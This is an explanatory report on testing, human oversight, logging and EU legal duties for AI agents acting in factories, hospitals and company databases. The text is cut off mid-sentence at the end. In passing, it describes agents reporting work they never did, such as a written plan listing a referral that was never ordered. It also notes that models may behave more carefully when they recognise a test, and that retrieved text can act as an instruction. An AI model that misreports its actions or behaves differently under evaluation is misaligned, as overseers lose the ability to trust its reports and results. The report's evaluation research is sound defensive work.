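# Testing, human oversight and logging of AI agents in factories, hospitals and enterprise software

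## AI agents in safety-critical work and the evidence asked of them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change something outside the model. A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a request, such as a database, a hospital's record system or a machine controller. Developers have begun to connect agents to production lines, patient records and company databases. Some of this work is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury, or serious damage to equipment, property or essential records.

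Aviation, the process industry, medicine and nuclear power have long-standing ways of deciding whether something new is safe enough to use. Engineers and doctors test it before release, build in limits that an operator cannot override, ask a second person to approve, introduce it gradually, keep logs, and write down why they think the whole system is acceptably safe. Much of the present work on agents investigates which of these methods still work when the agent picks its own next step.

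### What counts as an agent, and as a run

People use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for any product with a language model in it. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) had to write their own definition before surveying the field in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*. Their industrial agent acts autonomously in an industrial system to meet specified objectives, and it relies mainly on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, usually a language model) to interpret the situation, choose actions and carry them out. A chatbot that drafts a maintenance report for a technician falls outside that definition.

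What an assessor has to judge is the run: the whole sequence of states, tool calls, messages and results from the start of a task to its end. Researchers also call it a trajectory. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write it as

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

where s is the state of the system and its surroundings at each step, a is the action the agent selects (a tool call, a message, a handover to a person, a decision to stop), and m is a set of notes on the step, such as which tool the agent called, when, and which version of which document it had in hand. The notes may look like bookkeeping. Without them nobody can reconstruct afterwards why a step happened.

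A run also depends on much more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat what is tested as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and retry rules. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the person or institution that delegates the authority to act. A hospital that buys an agent based on another hospital's test results has changed E and U, and very probably H as well, so it can't assume the results still apply. Zhu and Cai leave patients and other affected people out of the formula and treat them separately, because these people bear the consequences without having delegated any authority.

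### Why acting needs different checks from answering

In a hypothetical case, a patient takes lithium, a drug with a narrow safe range that the kidneys clear from the blood. An agent at her clinic receives her renewal request, queries the record system for her latest kidney test, and gets a normal result. It then checks for interacting drugs, issues the renewal, and notes in her record that her monitoring is in order. The kidney result was eleven months old. A newer test from another hospital's laboratory showed declining function, but it was in a scanned letter that the agent's query did not cover.

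The fault is in the second step of the run, even though every part of the system worked as intended. The record system returned the data specified in the query, the model drew a reasonable conclusion from the number, and the prescription names the right patient, the right drug and her usual dose. A doctor who saw only the prescription would probably sign it, and a test of the final output would miss the fault.

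This case is hypothetical. Its outline comes from Mirto and colleagues, who use a plausible recommendation based on stale laboratory data as an illustration. They describe run-level evidence from clinical agents in service as scarce. Physicians trying to provoke failures have documented a simpler version of this failure in single responses, including some that failed to escalate.

If the same model had only answered a question about the renewal, a doctor would have read the answer and written the prescription herself, and she might have looked at the date on the kidney test. An agent's output takes effect directly unless someone deliberately adds a person or a piece of software to review it first. Less obviously, an agent's wrong action also affects its later runs, unlike a wrong answer, which ends with the conversation. The agent wrote "monitoring in order" into the record, and the next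 run, three months later, will read that note as a fact.

Safety engineers would describe the case in terms of a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in foreseeable conditions. Here the hazard is that a patient with failing kidneys continues to receive lithium. The harm is poisoning, which comes later and may not happen if somebody notices in time. The distinction is useful because most safeguards act after a hazard arises and before it causes harm.

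The case also shows the difference between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its intended use. If the clinic's specification told the agent to renew whenever the latest kidney result on file is normal, the agent passes verification. It fails validation because the clinic needed a recent result from wherever the patient had last had her blood tested, and nobody had written that down.

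Mirto and colleagues trace such failures to five assumptions behind ordinary component testing. Testers assume that the same test gives the same result twice, that parts which work separately (with some checks on how they fit together) will work as a whole, that requirements can be stated as inputs and outputs, that the test environment resembles the real one, and that a system which was correct at release stays correct. All five are harder to rely on with an agent. It may take a different route from the same starting point, for example, and "escalate when appropriate" is hard to state as an input and an output. In the lithium renewal, at least the second and third assumptions failed. Component tests are still right for the tools themselves, the software that checks request formats, and other parts of the system that behave the same way every time, but they cover less of what can go wrong.

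### Three agents and what they can damage

How strictly an AI agent needs to be checked depends on what a wrong action does, how quickly it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. An agent in a factory, one in a hospital and one in an office differ on all three.

The factory agent retunes the controller of a production line. A controller holds a temperature, pressure or speed at a target value by reading a sensor and adjusting a valve or motor, and its gains determine how strongly it responds when the reading drifts. The agent can change both the targets and the gains. If a gain is too high, the machine overshoots its target and oscillates, within seconds on a fast drive or over hours in a large furnace. This may scrap a batch, damage a spindle, stop the plant, or injure a worker standing close by. An engineer can quickly restore the old settings, but that doesn't undo the damage or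 injury. This agent is hypothetical, but one of the papers that Mirto and colleagues include describes a group of language-model agents that helps commission industrial drives, with a human in the loop.

The hospital agent is the one from the lithium case. It can issue, refuse or refer a renewal, and the harm from a wrong decision usually takes days or weeks to appear. The clinic can easily cancel a prescription until the pharmacy hands out the tablets. After that, it has to reach the patient, and nobody can undo a dose she has already taken. Refusing a renewal can also cause harm. If a renewal for a patient with epilepsy fails without anyone noticing, the patient may run out of medicine and have a seizure. Having the agent stop whenever it is in doubt is therefore safe only if a person takes over those cases.

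Everything happens faster with the enterprise agent, which has write access to live databases and can add, alter and delete records, and perhaps change who else may do so. An update command with no condition rewrites every row in a table in less time than a person needs to read the command. The agent or an administrator can roll the change back until the database commits it. After that, the company has to restore a backup and loses whatever customers and staff have entered since it was made, and other systems may already have sent invoices or payments based on the wrong data. If the agent's credentials also give it access to the backups, there may be nothing to restore. This work counts as safety-critical even if nobody is hurt, because the definition includes essential records, but people may well be hurt if the records hold allergies or maintenance dates.

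Zhu and Cai's review describes such differences in terms of how much authority an agent has, how long its goals, memory and credentials persist, and how closely its actions connect to live services, people and physical equipment. Authority ranges from recommending actions, through taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. These properties don't measure the model's capability, since even a weak model can hold broad credentials. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system which runs only pre-approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than a seemingly more limited agent with unrestricted network access.

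An agent's authority also depends on how people oversee it. A pharmacist who must approve each renewal before it goes out is a human in the loop. An engineer who watches the agent's changes on a screen and can step in is a human on the loop. The second arrangement takes less attention, but it only helps if the engineer can act before the harm occurs. There is often enough time for that at the clinic, but hardly ever with the database.

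### Claims, evidence and argument

A test result supports nothing in particular until someone says what it is meant to show. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false, for instance that at this clinic the agent never renews a drug on the monitoring list unless the patient has had the required tests within the required interval. Evidence is any observation or analysis that bears on the claim, such as a replay of two thousand old renewal requests in which the agent stopped each time a test was overdue. The argument is the reasoning meant to convince a sceptical reader that the evidence supports the claim. It has to cover why next year's requests will resemble the old ones, why the replayed records show what the live system would have shown, and how whoever judged the runs could recognise an overdue test. The last point deserves suspicion, because if the judge looked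 up the dates with the same query as the agent, the lithium renewal would have counted as a pass. Engineers call a structured, written version of the claim, evidence and argument an assurance case, or safety case.

### How thin the record from deployment is

Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers, all first made public between January 2019 and March 2026. They sorted each paper by its main concern and the kind of system it studied. Their counts give the best available picture of which concerns and systems the evidence covers.

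| What they recorded | Number of papers (of 262) |
|---|---|
| Main concern | behaviour 105; safety 61; several agents together 47; regulation 35; whether evidence stays valid over time 14 |
| Environment | simulated 175; real 54; none 27; unavailable or not applicable 6 |
| Human involvement | none 190; in the loop 33; on the loop 8; unavailable or not applicable 31 |

The human row shows only 41 papers in which a person took any part, and most of the remaining evidence describes agents working alone. That is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on supervision, such as a hospital that has a pharmacist oversee its agent. Only 14 papers address validity over time, although suppliers replace models and hospitals change their record systems. After each change, last year's tests may no longer apply.

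Of the 105 papers mainly about behaviour, 97 introduced a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. None contributed an assurance case. The largest body of evidence about agents therefore includes scores but no argument connecting them to a claim about a particular factory or clinic.

Any single count here is less reliable than the overall order, in which work on behaviour is the largest of the five groups and work on validity over time the smallest. One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody checked a sample of the papers that reviewer excluded. A second reviewer independently sorted the 262 papers by main concern, agreed on 226 of them, and put 10 rather than 14 under validity over time. Nobody repeated the coding of environment, human involvement or type of evidence. Mirto and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies, so the counts show only how much has been written.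 The collection also includes drones and other autonomous machines that contain no language model, and the coding does not record which papers those are. Without the 110 papers found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, validity over time and regulation fall to 6 papers each. Behaviour remains the largest group in each of the team's recounts, though among papers published before 2025 it leads regulation by only 14 to 13. Validity over time remains last or tied for last, except that when the team split safety in two, protection against deliberate attacks had even fewer papers from before 2025 (2 against 7).

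The industrial survey by Henkel and colleagues addresses the same question using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to operational use. Of the 88 publications they kept, 66 (75.0%) described systems at levels 4 to 6, meaning laboratory prototypes and early validation. Fourteen (15.9%) were at the research stage below that, and 8 (9.1%) reached levels 7 to 9. Those levels start at system prototypes, so the 8 systems were not necessarily in routine service. Few of the systems resembled the factory agent. Of the 230 purposes recorded, 71 were helping a human user and 23 were control. The most frequently reported limitation was uncertainty about how well the results would carry over to real plants. Two limitations tied for second: scarce or poor data, and invented or unstable output, which includes different behaviour on repeated runs.

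The survey has weaknesses of its own. A language model helped to screen titles and abstracts, with manual checks on a sample of the rejects. The search dates from 8 September 2025, a long time ago in this field, so the share of deployed systems could well be higher by now. A more basic problem is that both surveys count publications, and a manufacturer that runs an agent on its line has little reason to write a paper about it and some reason not to. The 9.1% figure shows how little outsiders can inspect, but it doesn't measure the share of industrial agents in service.

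Medicine doesn't appear to have better evidence. Mirto and colleagues cite a scoping review by Collaco and colleagues in which most agentic systems in healthcare were exploratory and had little clinical validation. Zhu and Cai, whose review runs to the end of August 2026, conclude that the means for agents to act have grown more convincingly than the evidence that outsiders can verify what they do. They chose representative examples instead of counting systems across a field, so their conclusion is a judgement and doesn't independently confirm the numbers. But their review includes more recent systems than the surveys do, so the surveys' age is less likely to explain the whole gap.

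### When the law will ask for evidence

In the European Union, the law will require providers of some agents to produce such evidence, though later than legislators first planned. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight and logging. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two new starting dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

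The delay occurred because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note of 20 November, warns companies against expecting a further extension, because legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. If the standards are delayed again, providers will have to work out for themselves what evidence is enough.

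These duties do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. The exemption suits a product that stays the same for years, but when an agent's supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, someone will have to decide whether a new model is a significant design change.

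These rules apply differently to the three agents. Annex III classifies systems by use, under headings such as recruitment, creditworthiness and critical infrastructure, so it covers an enterprise agent that sorts job applications but may not cover one that can delete a company's order history. The factory agent is affected by legislators' decision to take machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI that serves solely to optimise performance, in ways unrelated to safety, does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A retuning agent is meant to optimise performance, so whether it is high-risk will depend on whether a bad gain setting can hurt someone, which only a hazard analysis of that particular production line can establish.

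The hospital agent is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device also needs an outside body's assessment, according to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026). If so, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to it from 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still document their products and monitor them after sale under the Union's medical device law. The rules may change again. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements duplicated in the AI Act and medical device law, and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI-based devices, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee's position does not change the law in force, so for now a hospital or its supplier should plan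 for August 2028.

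## Testing whole runs before deployment

Most of the evidence a hospital or manufacturer can gather about an agent before release comes from tests. These tests have much the same parts in a clinic, a factory or an office, so the hospital agent can serve as an example for all three.

The tester starts with a scenario, which fixes the initial state, the request and the conditions during the run. For example, a patient on lithium might ask to renew her prescription when her record shows a normal kidney test from six weeks ago. Other scenarios might include an overdue test, a result that exists only in a scanned letter, or two patients with the same name.

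Nobody wants an untested agent to write real prescriptions, and companies can't hand over their customers' live data. Testers therefore build a simulated environment for the agent to act in, a set of stand-in tools that accept the same requests as the real ones but read and change invented records. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) addresses the data problem by generating a whole fictional company, with imitations of Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat. The imitations all draw on one shared set of company data, so they agree with each other, and software computes the right answer to each test question from the finished records.

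Each run has to begin from the same state so that changes made in one run don't affect the next. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark of doctors' tasks in a record system, starts a fresh server for every task. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the tester repeats each scenario several times. Software records every tool call, result and message during each run.

Testers then use a test oracle to decide whether each recorded run was acceptable. The oracle can be a rule, a reference answer, the simulator's end state, a person or another model. The score is the share of runs that pass, and it is very uncertain when there are only a few runs.

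### How a correct end state can hide an unsafe path

Suppose that in the lithium scenario the agent issues the renewal without opening the kidney test result. The result happens to be recent and normal, so the renewal is right and the final records are the same as if the agent had checked. An oracle that checks only the end state would pass this run, even though the same behaviour could poison a patient whose kidneys are failing.

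Tests of AI agents commonly grade a run by its end state. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes how τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, compares the final database with the one the task should produce. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested what graders miss by damaging correct runs from MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark. She deleted the laboratory lookup that has to come before an order but left the order in place. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 of these runs.

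Unaided agents made this kind of mistake much less often. Of 587 undamaged runs that the grader had accepted, a stricter checker flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify that decision. These tasks were short, and longer tasks have more steps that an agent could skip.

Checking only the agent's steps can also miss faults. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent entered a $15.50 purchase twice. The agent's reply was correct, and it had called the required tools in the right order. Only a check of the final records exposed the fault, by showing that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The agent's own account can also be wrong. In one PhysicianBench run, Claude Opus 4.6 included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never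 created the order for it. An oracle for the hospital agent therefore has to compare what the agent did, what the records now contain, and what the agent told people.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Engineers developed most test methods for systems whose behaviour they could describe in advance. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the assumptions behind those methods. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and extracted 240 test practices. They kept only assumptions that a method's description stated or directly implied, and found eight. The paper is about directing military forces, but civilian testers use many of the same methods.

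The last column of the table gives the nearest of the five mismatches that Mirto and colleagues describe between component testing and agents.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it | Nearest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Behaviour falls into classes, and one case can stand for its class | The agent composes new sequences of actions, so similar requests can carry very different risks | Specification |
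| Specifiable inputs | Testers know at design time what the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources during the run, and text it retrieves can act as an instruction | Environment |
| Fixed integration surface | The connected tools and services stay as tested | New tools and helper agents can join after approval | Environment |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so variation builds up along the run, and memory can link one trial to another | Determinacy |
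| Evidence currency | Results hold until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same | Temporal |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as set when the test was designed | The agent splits the goal into subgoals and reorders them, and may drift from what its user meant | Specification, in part temporal |
| Composability | Tested parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's free-text output becomes another's input, and nobody specified that exchange beforehand | Decomposition |
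| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to step in | Speed, opacity and sheer volume wear down the operator's understanding | None |

Bounded behaviour matters because testers cannot try every case. They sort cases into classes and try one from each, expecting the rest of the class to behave alike. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both are unit transfers, so a tester may put them in one class and try only the harmless one. The factory agent poses the same difficulty, because a 5% increase in gain is the same kind of tool call whether it goes to an empty conveyor or to a furnace in the middle of a batch.

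Testers have long dealt with random variation by repeating a trial and averaging the results, which relies on the trials being independent. If the agent keeps notes from one trial to the next, or if an early choice affects every later step, errors cluster and the usual formulas understate the uncertainty in the result.

The two lists overlap heavily. Mirto and colleagues group changing data, external services and people's responses under environment mismatch. Richard and colleagues divide these into the inputs an agent receives and the tools it can reach. Supervisability has no direct counterpart among the mismatches because it concerns the operator and the system together.

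The two groups drew on different sources, which lends some support to both lists. One worked from military test documents and the other mainly from research on agent evaluation, software assurance and software that controls physical equipment. But neither group ran an experiment to measure how much harm a weakened assumption does. Richard and colleagues say that they inferred the strain on these assumptions from how agents and methods work, and that classified programmes may already have answers that public documents don't show. Some of these difficulties are old, as Mirto and colleagues add. Testers of distributed software have dealt with unpredictable behaviour for decades, as engineers of physical control systems have with stale readings. Mirto and colleagues consider three things new, or much worse, in agents: the open-ended choice of actions, the use of ordinary language as an interface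 between parts, and memory that changes behaviour during service.

### What still works

Many older testing methods still work if testers apply them to the right parts of the system. For example, the hospital's prescription tool should reject a dose without a unit no matter what sent the request, and an ordinary component test can confirm that it does.

An interface contract states what one piece of software must send another and what it may expect back. The contract for the laboratory tool could require it to send a date and a source with every result, and to return an error when either is missing. In the lithium case, this would have shown the model how old the kidney test was, but it would not have solved the problem, because the query never reached the scanned letter. Testers can also recheck a tool against its contract when the supplier changes it. Natural-language instructions work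 as informal contracts between agents and tools, and they can change without anyone noticing.

Fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a failure to see what happens, suits agents particularly well. Mirto and colleagues recommend injecting faults into tool responses and the messages between agents. A tester can make the laboratory tool time out, return last year's result, or return the right result for the wrong patient, and then see whether the agent stops, asks a person or carries on. With the enterprise agent, the tester could have the database report a failure after it has saved the change, which could lead the agent to make the same change twice. Hazard analysis still helps when it examines one tool call or handover at a time. None of these methods can show that a whole run will be sound, even if each part is, so researchers have built benchmarks of whole tasks.

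### Factory controllers

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that reads a line's sensors and commands its motors, conveyors and grippers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write programs for it. In its example of a failure, a gripper must hold a part before a lift rises. The generated program tells the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that, though still within its normal range, the lift rises without the part. The commands are correct and in the right order, so a check of the program's text or outputs would find nothing wrong.

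PLCWorld catches this by running the program in a closed loop with a simulated plant. In every scan, a cycle of 10 milliseconds in one of the tasks, three things happen:

(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)

Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ, Δt)

Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The program reads the sensor inputs X, updates its memory C and issues commands Y. The state of the plant P then changes over the scan interval Δt, depending on those commands and on outside conditions θ, such as how fast the gripper closes. The new state determines the next sensor readings, so a program that commands the lift too early must continue from the state that results.

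The benchmark has 100 tasks, each tested under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. Its oracle is a set of rules about the plant, with separate results for task success and safety. A task succeeds if the plant reaches the goal before the deadline, with the required events in the required order. A safety violation occurs if the program breaks any stated constraint, for example by moving a device when an interlock (a condition that must hold before a movement may start) is not satisfied.

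GPT-5.5, the best of the six models used directly, succeeded in 62.65% of cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 61.17%, a difference well within the margin of error. AutoPLC, a workflow in which GPT-5.5 also retrieves examples, compiles its program and repairs errors, was not clearly better, at 63.00%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 24.51% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Few failures were due to slowness, since doubling the final deadline raised no model's success rate by more than 1.34 percentage points.

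Without the separate safety verdict, the benchmark would have counted some unsafe runs as successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in 758 runs and broke a safety rule in 71 of them, about 9%. For GPT-5.5, it was 16 of 889 completed runs. On the hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

Kim and colleagues checked the oracle with unusual care. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, which led to 18 revisions. The correct reference programs and 72 alternative programs passed every case, which shows that the rules accept more than one solution. The team also wrote 542 faulty programs, each meant to break a particular rule, and the oracle caught every one under at least one condition.

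PLCWorld applies to the factory agent only indirectly, because a PLC program is fixed before it runs, whereas the agent changes settings while the line is moving. To test the agent itself, a team would need the same kind of loop, with the agent's changes as an additional input.

### Medical records

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians. The agent works with a server that holds de-identified records of about 100 patients. The agent can look up results, record observations and order drugs, tests or referrals. The benchmark compares the agent's answers with a reference and checks its orders against rules.

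Some of the highest scores come from *Cura 1T* (July 2026), in which developers report on their own healthcare model. A version trained specially for this benchmark completed 97.3% of the tasks, the released model 94.0%, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison 93.7%. In Ghafouri's November study, two smaller, openly available models passed only 48% and 45% of their runs on the original tasks plus 15 she had added.

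Much of a gap like this can come from the harness, the software around the model. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes a second version of MedAgentBench that kept the environment but gave the agent a new prompt, worked examples, memory and easier tools. With these changes, GPT-4.1, a much older model, reached 91%. The Cura developers likewise gave their model dedicated read and write tools, whereas in the original MedAgentBench the agent has to write out its requests as text. A hospital that reads the 97.3% figure should ask which harness produced it and whether its own supplier uses the same one.

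The simulated record system also confirms each order without saving it. *Same Patient, Different Order* counted 189 service requests sent over 1,000 runs, and none of them were on the server afterwards. The benchmark can therefore test the orders an agent sends, but not how the agent behaves when it later encounters the consequences of an earlier order, such as a note that monitoring is in order. The grader also accepts runs with a missing laboratory check, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever making that check.

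### Business software

CRM-Agent-Bench comes from Salesforce, which sells the kind of software the benchmark imitates. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the records and procedures a company uses to serve its customers. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, travel, payments and customer support. Another language model plays the customer and responds to the agent's messages. Like a real customer, it receives only those messages and has no access to the database or the tool calls.

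Every task comes with its own list of checks, drawn from six kinds. They cover the actions the agent must take, the details of those actions, their order, the content of the reply, the final state of the records, and things the agent must not do or change. For task i the result is

Yᵢ = ∏ c(τᵢ, x_T)

where each check c looks at the run τ and the final records x_T and returns 1 or 0. The product is 1 only if every check on the list passes, so a polite reply can't make up for a missing refund. Software performs all the checks except those on the wording of the reply, which go to a model.

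In the first round, published in October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the sixteen systems, at 83.60%, and the top eight were within three points of each other. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56.35%. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues analysed in detail, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, because in roughly one task out of ten the agent gave a satisfactory answer about work it had not done correctly.

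On the 165 tasks that forbid something, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. The higher figure may overstate how well the systems hold back, since an agent that does nothing also respects every prohibition. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be missing because the model declined it, the model failed to act, or the software never offered it the tool. To find out whether an enterprise agent will refrain from deleting records, a company has to test it with the delete command available and on a task that gives it a reason to use the command.

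### Where test results mislead

Simulator results support claims about the real world only as far as the simulator behaves like it. Kim and colleagues never compared their simulated plant's responses with measurements from physical equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and bending. They also ran the programs on a second, independent software controller, and the two controllers agreed on success and safety in all 5,570 paired cases. This is good evidence that PLCWorld executes programs correctly, but it doesn't test whether the simulated plant is realistic, because both controllers were connected to the same one. The missing comparison with physical equipment is probably the largest gap for the factory agent, because a controller gain that lets the process settle in simulation may make it oscillate on a line with a worn valve.

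Simulated offices have a similar weakness. Gruenbaum and colleagues raised the average realism score of their invented companies from 61.8 to 97.0, and a detector built to find artificial records flagged none. But records can look real even if the people in them don't behave like real customers, who forget to mention things, change their minds and reply days later. A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in service, in which case even a realistic simulator would overstate how carefully the model behaves.

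Model graders, usually called judges, bring errors of their own. Raw detection rates are a poor measure of a judge, since one that flags every run catches every fault. Ghafouri therefore gave six judges each damaged run and its correct original separately, and measured

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flagged only the damaged run, b₀₁ the pairs in which it flagged only the correct one, and n all pairs. A judge that can't tell them apart scores zero. Shown only the final answer, the judges scored about zero on faults that leave the answer unchanged, and under one set of instructions they flagged 56% of correct runs. With the full run, including the data that the record system had returned, the average over all faults was 0.75.

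Showing judges the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported clinical values, by 0.18. Judges had called 40 sampled runs of this kind safe, but in nine of them the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Using a model adapted for medicine didn't solve the problem either. MedGemma, one such model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none.

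False alarms become the bigger problem when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contain a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Hidden faults were about that rare in her undamaged runs, so staff at a clinic that relied on such a judge would investigate three false warnings for each real one. Her judges were openly available models of modest size, and stronger ones may do better. Richard and colleagues cite other work in which judges' verdicts changed when testers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning, and a doctored reasoning trace raised the false positive rate by up to 90%. They conclude that judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

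Tests written as ordinary software can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, graded by automatic tests, that AI developers long used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI selected problems with many failures, that rate doesn't apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems it found still make up about one in six of the 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, while the faulty tests lower them. *Cura 1T* describes a smaller fault in test software. Its MedAgentBench score rose from 84.7% to 97.3% over several rounds, and one of the steps was a repair to the test software that restored the intended prompt.

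An oracle can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the system it checks. Kim and colleagues tested Agents4PLC, a workflow in which GPT-5.5 writes a controller program and the properties that a formal verifier will check. One task was to release a part onto a receiver. A sensor confirms that the receiver has the part, but both the program and the properties required this signal before the release. The program passed verification and then waited forever, since the signal could come only after the release. This happened even though GPT-5.5 had derived the properties from the published requirements without access to the program. A person, or at least a different model, should probably write the checks, though people misread specifications too.

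### Tests adapted to agents

The most developed adaptation is the path-level oracle, which judges the sequence of steps as well as its result. For the lithium renewal, a rule could require that the run cont

ain a kidney result for the same patient, from within the monitoring interval, before any call to issue the drug. The rule works regardless of how the agent words its messages or what other steps it takes. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and describe the agent's actions precisely enough for software to recognise them.

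Ghafouri's rule-based checker found 71% of the 416 faults she had planted, including every skipped laboratory check, but none of the 60 orders that carried a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral. A majority vote of the six judges found 87%, including all 60 of those orders. Together, the checker and the judges found 97% without access to the benchmark's reference answers. They complement each other because they miss different faults. Adding more judges helped little, as the best single judge scored 0.81 on Δ and all six together scored about 0.85. However, Ghafouri had used the checker to select her correct runs, so the study can't show how often the checker would reject a good one. The 97% also comes from runs that each contained exactly one fault, of a kind she had chosen in advance.

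Generated adversarial scenarios are at an earlier stage. Software, or another model, would search for starting conditions and tool responses that lead the agent into a hazard, so that tests aren't limited to what testers imagine. Mirto and colleagues list this among their directions for research. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from automated driving, where a developer declares the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and testers draw scenarios from that range and report how much of it they have covered. A clinic could declare a range by drug, age group, number of laboratories and type of record. This would be harder to write down than a list of road types, and harder still where an opponent is trying to cause failures, as in war or, for the enterprise agent, fraud. PLCWorld contains a modest version, in which the models are given the range of possible gripper speeds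 but not the particular values they will encounter.

Reporting the variation between runs takes only computing time and changes how a score should be interpreted. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of the 555 CRM tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks passed in one of those rounds and failed in the other. Over three rounds, it completed 85.53% of tasks on average and 78.20% in all three. For a company that sends its agent the same kind of request every day, the second figure is more useful. Kim and colleagues also report each of their three repetitions, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate ranged from 49.26% to 56.03%.

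Differences of that size can hide the improvement a developer wants to show. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. A hospital that compares two suppliers' agents on a single run of each scenario could easily choose the worse one.

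## What a number of passed tests can prove

Suppose doctors review the hospital agent's first 250 renewals, a number taken from a pilot in Utah, and find nothing wrong. Even if the doctors miss nothing and next year's requests resemble these, the clinic can only put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. It can't conclude that the agent never fails, because an agent that fails once in 500 renewals would more likely than not get through 250 without a failure.

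### From clean runs to a failure rate

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers therefore look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 1.2% for 250 clean renewals and about 0.24% for 1,250. It is usually called a 95% upper limit because an agent with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being that safe, which would also depend on how likely the agent was to be that safe, as judged before the test.

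A short record without failures proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals, and finds that ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take 598 clean approvals. Even at a 0.5% failure rate, an agent would fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions.

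The limit rises once a failure occurs. With k failures in n runs, testers look for the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

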